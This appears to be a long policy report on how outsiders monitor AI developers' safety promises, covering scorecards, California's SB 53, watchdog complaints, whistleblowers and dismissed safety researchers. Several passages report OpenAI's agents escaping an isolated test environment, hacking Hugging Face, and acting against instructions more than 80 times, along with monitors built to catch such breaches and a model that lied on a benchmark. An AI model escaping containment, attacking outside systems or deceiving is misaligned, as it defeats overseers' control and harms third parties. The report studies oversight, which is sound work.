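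Yes-or-no scores can still mislead. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, partly because half of them made no such models and so had nothing to mark. They did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, averaging 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. A company may score zero because it guards its weights badly, or because it guards them well but keeps its methods secret from potential thieves.

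The study also has no baseline, so a company that tested its models for dangerous abilities before it signed would get the same points as one that started testing because it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report what they changed, which would at least give outsiders something to check.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, uses 100 indicators to score what developers disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition. That edition introduced new indicators and scored several companies for the first time, so the fall reflects those changes as well as any loss of openness.

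FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the index was already influencing discussions inside the companies, and cited the growing number that answer the survey. But answering a survey takes a company very little effort, and Tegmark has an obvious interest in the index mattering. There is slightly better evidence that scorecards help other campaigners. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of a similar ranking, which has scored technology companies on users' rights since 2015. The analysis drew on internal documents and interviews with people from companies and campaign groups, and found that the ranking gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. Such information helps with reporting a problem, but a response still depends on others.

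### The retreat from pledges to pause

Several developers once promised to stop developing or releasing a model if their safeguards fell behind its abilities. FLI's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic's reasons for the change it made in February 2026 are the best documented. Gallagher reports two explanations in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the watchdog group the Midas Project. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting those capabilities could have forced a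 very expensive slowdown. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

Karnofsky's point matters for outsiders who rely on developers' own tests, because a strict promise gives a company more to gain from misjudging a test in its own favour, and outsiders are poorly placed to catch that. A looser promise with honest test results might leave them better informed. But if a company drops a promise when it starts to bind, the promise can't have restrained the company much. The same commercial pressure may lead the company to skew its test results even under a looser promise.

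The companies have partly replaced these pledges with support for a joint pause. FLI notes that each such proposal depends on well-resourced developers in several countries, including the US and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. The proposals do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. No monitor could catch a company breaking such a commitment, because nobody has defined a breach.

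Outsiders spotted Anthropic's change and publicised it widely, so noticing and reporting were not the weak steps here. FLI's reviewers asked the company to reverse the change, but critics were still making the same complaint in November.

### A law that holds developers to their own rules

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turned some voluntary promises into legal duties. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and not make misleading statements about whether they do. The developer still decides what the framework contains and can change it later. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, who called the law's minimum standard low: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

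California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. The office also planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to the law firm Jenner & Block's client note *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). An outsider who finds a breach can therefore now report it to that office.

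But the penalty is small. The developer in the earlier invented example gained $20 million by skipping a test and lost $15 million from bad publicity if somebody exposed it. A single $1 million penalty would raise the loss to $16 million, so the developer would still skip the test even if exposure and punishment were certain. The penalty would change that decision only if the skipped test counted as at least five violations.

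Under the law, it also matters which document a company names as its framework. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner framework to satisfy the law and kept its detailed policy voluntary. The thinner document defines levels of risk but ties no binding safeguards to them. A monitor could therefore show that Anthropic had broken its better-known voluntary policy without showing that it had broken the law. OpenAI has also had two documents since May 2026, which complicated one of the Midas Project's two complaints against it.

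### The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project pointed out that the framework required extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

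OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, read the documents and found no ambiguity. According to Gallagher, two other outside analysts reached the same conclusion.

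Even on OpenAI's reading, whether the rule applied depended on how autonomous the model was. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on tests it considered reasonable substitutes. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it at the time of release and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. It may have done all three honestly, but outsiders could check only the rule and OpenAI's interpretation of it.

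The September complaint looked simpler. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its obligations under SB 53 and a European code. The framework lists four types of risk (cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model) and describes three tiers for each of the main ones. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project found OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

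OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, rating Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework does not include an assessment of loss of control. This gap was awkward for OpenAI because its own models had escaped from a test environment in July.

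OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* supports the complaint less firmly than the news coverage suggests. The company commits to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and to reviewing the tiers before it accepts any remaining risk. It also says it publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting". These passages do not plainly promise to publish the tiers, so OpenAI could have assigned them internally and kept them private. The framework describes OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation as still exploratory.

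The complaint is strongest on loss of control. The framework says that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, so some details of that estimate should be published. Forlini reports that the system cards had no section on loss of control. OpenAI could answer that it published the details elsewhere, or that most of its loss-of-control tiers are also exploratory.

By early December 2026, OpenAI did not appear to have corrected either omission, and the attorney general had not announced a case over either complaint. When *Fortune* asked about the first complaint in February, the attorney general's office said it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

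The volunteers who complained about Chinese factories had an easier task than the Midas Project because they could compare an official reading with a numerical limit that the factory had not written. The Midas Project met two of the conditions that helped those complaints, since it published its findings and an authority could act on them. It had more trouble with verification, because a developer that writes its own rules can leave room to dispute their meaning.

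### What an investigation found that outsiders had not

California did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over a different matter. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, and around the start of October the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a legal demand for more information. The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). News coverage of the suit does not connect it to the Midas Project's complaints.

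The investigation produced a higher count of incidents than outside researchers had. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is also more than the company had disclosed publicly. The researchers had found some incidents, in which agents used websites or communicated with one another in ways OpenAI did not intend, but outsiders can find an escaped agent only if it leaves traces they can see.

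California has legal powers, but it did not get full access either. It accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company had not answered some of the state's detailed questions. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

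California drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, which may make other developers more reluctant to publish theirs. A court would reduce that risk by imposing heavier consequences for hiding an incident than for reporting one.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that since July it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The hack, the publicity and the investigation all came within a few months, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed to these changes.

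### Other broken promises and some changes of course

Google has faced similar complaints. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published the model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. People could already use the model by then, but Google held that full documentation could wait until the experimental stage was over. That September, Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that civil society groups were still worried that Google DeepMind's way of releasing models broke its commitments.

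The Midas Project made a related complaint in February 2026 about Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini 3. An updated version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new risk tests after a "material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that Google first said the earlier tests still applied, then said it had run additional ones. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggests that the updated Deep Think had already been running on a new model. Google said more in response to the questions, but the new model card may have been due that week anyway.

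xAI set itself an unusually clear limit in August 2025, six months after its deadline for publishing a full framework. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, though Gallagher points out that a coding agent that acts by itself may be more dangerous, not less. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. xAI may have improved the model because of the limit, but a result just inside it also recalls the auditors in Gujarat, whose invented readings clustered just below the legal maximum. One score cannot distinguish between the two.

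A much larger change followed pressure over OpenAI's structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in December 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. The Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025) reports that more than 50 organisations petitioned California's attorney general, Bonta, in April 2025 to investigate. OpenAI dropped the plan in May. WTOP's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) reports that it did so after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and with nonprofit groups.

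Both attorneys general had legal oversight of the restructuring, so the petitioners were appealing to officials who could stop it. The villagers in Uganda who complained directly to district administrators were in a similar position. But the attorneys general had been reviewing the plan for months and might have objected without a petition. OpenAI was also fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, one of its founders.

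| Case | What the company had promised | Its answer to critics | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Extra safeguards at high cybersecurity risk | They apply only to highly autonomous models, and the wording was ambiguous | No known correction |
| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | To estimate risks with tiers and publish details of its assessments | It is confident that it complies | No known correction |
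| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | To be open about safety tests | The release was experimental | Model card about three weeks later |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | New tests after a material improvement | Earlier tests applied, and it had run more | Model card for a newer model a week later |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | No release of a model that lies more than half the time | The limit does not cover coding models | A later model scored just inside the limit |
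| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | A nonprofit mission to benefit humanity | The board meant to strengthen the nonprofit | OpenAI dropped the plan to transfer control |

Pressure can also come from a competitor. In September 2026, after Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but found that the access fell short of Altman's promise. The promise was voluntary, but because it was public, critics could judge the agreements against it.

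### Pressure on the monitors

Groups that check a developer can face legal demands from it. In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring, including the Midas Project and Encode. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. Both groups denied taking his money. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that Encode's subpoena also asked for private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill.

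A company may reasonably ask whether an opponent in court is paying its critics, but it is harder to see why that required messages about a safety bill. Whatever the motive, answering a subpoena takes time and legal help, which a small group can spare much less easily than OpenAI can. It may also make sources wonder who will eventually read what they send. The volunteer's dilemma suggests that such burdens matter a great deal, and few groups volunteer to read system cards line by line in the first place.

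Some of the pressure comes from political groups that the industry funds. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has spent tens of millions of dollars and campaigned against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes a finding by Johnston of the Midas Project that Leading the Future's sister organisation, Build American AI, had paid a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future responded that an outside vendor had used the service without its knowledge, and that it had ended the contract.

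Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz also connected Build American AI to two social media accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides of the debate. One mocked people who worry about AI, and the other, called "John Doomer", posed as one of them and posted violent messages. An invented extremist can discredit real monitors who have never threatened anyone, and readers can't easily tell which accounts are fake.

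Monitors can sometimes push back through publicity. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised $50 million to the super PAC Leading the Future. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that, after an intense backlash, Brockman would not keep the promise. This is a fairly direct example of the loss from publicity, R, changing somebody's behaviour, though it concerned a political donation and not a safety claim.

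### Checking and campaigning

Most of the groups in these cases both check developers, by comparing what the developers said with what they did, and campaign to change what developers do or what others think of them. The November 2026 statement against Anthropic closely mixes the two activities.

The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published the statement under the title "MisAnthropic" on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reported that the signatories included two Nobel laureates and co-founders of Hugging Face and xAI. Some wanted AI development to slow down, while others wanted it to speed up.

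Some of the statement's charges are much easier to check than others. Comparing the two versions of Anthropic's policy confirms that it removed its pledge of a unilateral pause. The charge that it tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York can be checked against its letters and the amendments it sought, although people may disagree about whether a particular amendment would weaken a bill. The headline charge, "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", is a judgment that a reader could reject while accepting every fact in the statement, for example because FLI's panel ranked Anthropic first.

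The signatures show that eminent people were worried, but they add no evidence about Anthropic's tests, because a laureate in economics or physics has no more access to those tests than any other outsider.

Campaigning can help because an accurate finding that nobody hears about may achieve little. In the Chinese experiment, public complaints worked much better than private ones with the same facts. The statement was also well timed to influence investors, many of whom were about to decide whether to buy the shares. But a campaign group has a motive to read an unclear promise in the least favourable way, and if it does that often, people may stop believing it when it is right. The Midas Project's complaint about Deep Think partly guards against this by setting out the promise, the release and the company's answers, so readers can judge for themselves.

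### Why the cases do not isolate the effect of monitoring

The same groups monitor every leading developer, so there is no unmonitored developer to compare them with. Other pressures have changed at the same time. FLI reports that five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached. Those frameworks might have improved just as much without any scorecard. Competition, meanwhile, may have pushed companies to abandon their pledges to pause, and monitoring could have slowed that retreat without stopping it.

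The complaints are also a biased sample. Watchdogs publish the broken promises they find, but not the tests that developers ran because they feared exposure. If developers behave better because they expect scrutiny, as the Javanese officials did, the number of corrections will understate the effect of monitoring. Cases where a company changed course have the opposite bias, because campaigners tend to claim credit for decisions the company might have made anyway.

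There are too few AI developers for a randomized trial across companies, but a watchdog could randomize how it handles its findings. Suppose it collects 40 discrepancies between what developers promised and what they published. It picks 20 at random to publish and sends the other 20 to the companies privately. If the companies correct 13 of the published discrepancies and 4 of the private ones, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. Like the Chinese trial, this one would compare two ways of complaining. To test whether complaining helps at all, the watchdog could add a third group of discrepancies that it records but does not report. Keeping quiet about a dangerous breach for the sake of an experiment would be wrong, so the method suits smaller matters, such as late reports and missing sections in system cards.

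## Case and survey evidence on AI developers' own staff

Some OpenAI employees could presumably tell how the company had judged the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex, and whether it had privately estimated the risk of losing control of GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders could not. Staff at AI developers have raised the alarm several times since 2024. In the best-documented cases, someone noticed the problem and reported it, but getting the company to respond was harder, and some who spoke up lost their jobs.

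### OpenAI's exit agreements

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the company wanted him to promise never to disparage it. He refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. Journalists reported the terms in mid-May. Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the promise. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, credit the media coverage for this reversal and note that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

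This is the clearest case of an AI developer correcting its conduct after a disclosure by staff, but OpenAI's other troubles that month may have contributed. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team for controlling future superintelligent AI, had just resigned. The company had also withdrawn a ChatGPT voice, apparently to appease the actor Scarlett Johansson, according to VentureBeat. The best-known protest, an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", came too late to explain the change. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published it in June, complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

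Another staff complaint from May had a different result. Leike said his team had been "struggling for compute", the computing power it needed for research. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* contrasts this with OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute. OpenAI responded to the departures by closing the team and spreading its work across the company.

The difference between the two cases resembles the one between wages and gravel on the Javanese roads. Journalists could quote the exit agreement, everyone with equity had a personal reason to object to it, and OpenAI could fix it with a memo. But only the company knew how much compute it had and who was using it. Few employees outside Leike's team would have lost anything if OpenAI broke its compute promise, and keeping it would have taken compute away from products.

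### Warnings before the Hugging Face hack

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated *New York Times* report, they were told that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could ship on time. The employees said no extra safeguards followed. Other staff had raised similar concerns for months. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them.

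Several people spoke up inside the company, where a complaint takes one email, so free-riding was not the problem here. The exchange became public only after the hack. Congress did not learn of it from OpenAI either. According to the lawmakers' later letter, the company's August reply to questions from Rep. Casar omitted the warnings.

The warnings seem to have been right. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that when OpenAI ran its new monitoring systems on a replay of the incident in October, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That figure probably overstates the monitors' ability, because OpenAI built them after it knew what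 the agents had done. But even a few hours' notice might have been enough to shut the agents down.

By the autumn OpenAI was responding differently. It paused training of its most advanced models after new safeguards failed to keep one of them off the internet. It then announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. Those researchers had no more formal power than the two who wrote the emails. But by then OpenAI had suffered a public disaster, and a state attorney general and members of Congress were asking questions. This is weak evidence, because it compares two different sets of warnings at one company, but it fits Fox's point that voice works better when someone with enforcement powers is also involved.

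### Three dismissals

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face hack. Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose written reasoning humans cannot read. Wang had campaigned for slower development of the most advanced AI.

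The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried in Hindustan Times. On 1 September, the news site The Information published a story about a new technique in Astra that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face inquiry. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

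OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

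The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about the proposal on readable reasoning and removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, so it is unclear what OpenAI objected to.

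Outsiders do not know which information OpenAI believes the researchers mishandled, who received it, or whether any of it reached The Information. The researchers and Greenblatt deny being the source. The dispute is harder to settle because neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether the disappearing messages contained secrets. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's words could describe anything from a pretext to misconduct that no company could overlook, and grants that a company may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal.

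Critics have mostly believed the researchers. Koch (2026), writing with a former lab employee and another supporter of whistleblowers, points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI fired them two days after its president signed a voluntary accord that included working with independent evaluators. Twenty House Democrats led by Casar called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions, including what they had shared and why that justified firing them. Neither the timing nor the lawmakers' suspicion shows what happened.

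The effect on other staff depends more on what they can learn from the case than on who is right. If OpenAI had published a clear rule and shown that the researchers broke it, their colleagues would know how to stay safe while talking to an evaluator. Without that, they have to guess what is allowed, and the cautious choice is to say less. Korbak says former colleagues have told the three researchers that they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a grievance, but such fear would be a natural reaction.

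OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter. One of these, that OpenAI keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, was easy to check, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. The letter may have made backing out more embarrassing, but OpenAI was already finalising contracts when it replied. The researchers also asked for written rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. Assessors working inside the company will learn much less if staff are unsure what they may tell them.

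Sayidali and colleagues describe an earlier case with the same difficulty. In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and that she had discriminated against a male employee, an accusation she denies. Employers rarely put retaliation in writing, so the outcome of such disputes depends largely on which side bears the burden of proof.

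### Whom California's law protects

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. It also protects some staff who report on their employers. The protection depends on who reports, what they report and whom they tell.

It is strongest for a "covered employee", whom Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition clearly includes people who test models for dangerous abilities. It might also include anyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model can count as such an incident, but the courts have not yet decided how far it extends.

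A covered employee may report either a breach of SB 53 (such as ignoring the framework or making a false statement about it) or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", even if the company has broken no law. To count as catastrophic, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report, even if it turns out to be wrong.

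Under SB 53, a whistleblower's report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out journalists, campaign groups and outside evaluators such as METR. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

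California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside the covered group who report a breach of the law to the government or a manager. Because SB 53 makes it illegal to violate a published framework, the general law now also covers reports of such violations.

| What the person does | Covered employee | Other employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the attorney general that the developer broke its framework | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
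| Tells the attorney general about a catastrophic risk that breaks no law | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Tells a journalist or outside evaluator about either | Not explicitly protected | Not explicitly protected | Not protected |

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. According to the text of the law on FindLaw, the employee must show that the protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. A court can also block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other staff. These rules matter more than the fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.5% of the equity Kokotajlo stood to lose.

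The three researchers OpenAI dismissed could use the rules in a lawsuit only if they had first made a protected report. Talking to METR or Greenblatt would not count. Warning a manager that new designs were becoming impossible to monitor might count, but only if they could connect the warning to a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53. If they could also show that the warning contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to produce strong evidence of the misconduct it has declined to describe in public.

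Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The person who reports gets a monthly update, and directors and officers see the reports and responses at least every quarter, except those accused in a report. Under this rule, a warning like the one before the Hugging Face hack should reach the board if an employee sends it through the channel. The Institute for Law & AI points out that companies may still try to work out who sent a report, and that company lawyers, whose duty is to the company, could run the channel.

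The institute's further criticism, that the attorney general's channel does not guarantee confidentiality, seems too harsh. The law lets covered employees use an existing state hotline. According to a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review.

### What the late amendments removed

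The committee's analysis also lists changes that legislators made to SB 53 to satisfy its opponents. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty for other breaches from $10 million to $1 million, and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. An earlier analysis from the California Legislature describes a version that protected any employee who reported a critical risk, but the final law protects only the covered group.

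Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, presents the law's whistleblower protections as much weaker than advertised. According to the San Francisco Public Press, State Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored the bill, could not recall key details of its last-minute changes two months after they were made.

The effect of protecting a narrower group depends on what is being reported. An engineer who finds that the company lied about following its framework is protected even if their job doesn't involve safety, but one outside the covered group who sees something dangerous but legal has lost protection that the earlier version offered. Excluding contractors seems worse for checking safety claims. Developers often hire contractors to attack their models and run safety tests, so contractors may be the first to see that a test went badly or never took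 place. Those who work full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are employees, but few would want to rely on that when deciding whether to speak up.

### Protection outside California

New York's general whistleblower law fills some of these gaps. The Institute for Law & AI notes that it covers contractors as well as employees, and that it protects reports of a danger to public health or safety even if only one person might be harmed. The EU's whistleblower directive extends protection to family members. Similar protection would be useful around San Francisco, where an employee's spouse often works in AI too. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act.

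The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a proposed US federal law, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says it would cover reports of security weaknesses, breaches of federal law and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with bipartisan support and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, it will expire and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds them eager to investigate technology companies but unclear about what AI legislation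 they will pursue.

### When many employees know

When several employees know about the same breach, each may free-ride by leaving the others to report it. In an invented example, ten employees know about a skipped safety test, and each would give up $500,000 to see the company exposed. Each also has $2 million in equity. If they think speaking out carries a 5% risk of losing it, the expected cost is $100,000, and the volunteer's dilemma gives a 17% chance that all ten stay silent. If the company then fires somebody for talking to outsiders and the employees raise their estimate of the risk to 20%, the expected cost rises to $400,000 and the chance that nobody speaks rises to 78%. At 25%, the cost equals the benefit and self-interested employees all stay silent. A few unexplained dismissals could therefore make it much less likely that anyone speaks out, even if most people who do so keep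 their jobs.

The model leaves out conscience and loyalty. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose the money, and one such person in a group of ten is enough. People who believe in a company's mission may be the most troubled when it breaks a promise, but also the most reluctant to embarrass it. The three dismissed researchers wrote that they were proud to have worked at OpenAI, and they seem to have spent months arguing their case internally before criticising the company in public.

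Many employees leave without speaking out. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16, and described the others as "individually giving up", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. Leaving is easier than reporting for employees whom competitors want to hire, but it removes the people best able to notice the next problem. Outsiders learn little from a resignation unless the person says which promise the company broke.

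Employees act together when it is safe. In November 2023, 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate Sam Altman as chief executive. In July 2026, Wang and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Wang guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of staff at the leading developers, which would imply a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000 employees.

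The petition figure is not a survey result, because the signatories chose themselves and those who did not sign may have disagreed, been afraid or never seen the petition. A survey would have to draw employees at random and report how many replied. The signatures also don't show whether a developer ran a particular test. To find that out, an outside group would have to ask about specific breaches, ideally with the protected method that Boudreau and colleagues used in Bangladesh. The petition does suggest that many employees will put their names to a general concern when a thousand colleagues do the same. But an accusation against one's own employer usually rests on what a handful of people know, so employees who make one lack the protection of a large group.

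### The case for secrecy

AI developers have good reasons to keep some information from outsiders. The design of a leading model may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and it is also a target for spies. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. A company that never punished leaks could not keep its models secure, and developers promise security in their safety frameworks.

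Secrecy can also help safety more directly. If an employee reveals that a technique makes models more powerful but harder to monitor, competitors may copy it, even if the employee meant to expose the danger. After The Information's story about Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, raised a similar concern, warning of a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

Even companies that welcome outside evaluators limit what employees may tell them. When Anthropic gave METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees, it told employees to share information with them but excluded some categories, including model architectures, that it considered especially likely to leak. An evaluator might need some of the excluded information, such as whether a new architecture makes a model's reasoning harder to read. But Anthropic employees can tell in advance which subjects are off limits.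 Korbak and his colleagues say they did not have that certainty at OpenAI, whose spokeswoman said only that Signal was not an approved way to talk to outsiders.

Anthropic's policy on internal reports includes anonymous channels and a promise of no retaliation, so it is more specific than OpenAI's public assurance that it does not fire people for raising concerns. Neither statement shows how either company treats a report that would delay a profitable model.

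Invited evaluators face a milder version of the employees' problem because they need the company's permission to keep working. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from a pilot of this kind of access. METR also declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. It may have known too little about them, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has reason to be careful about defending its sources.

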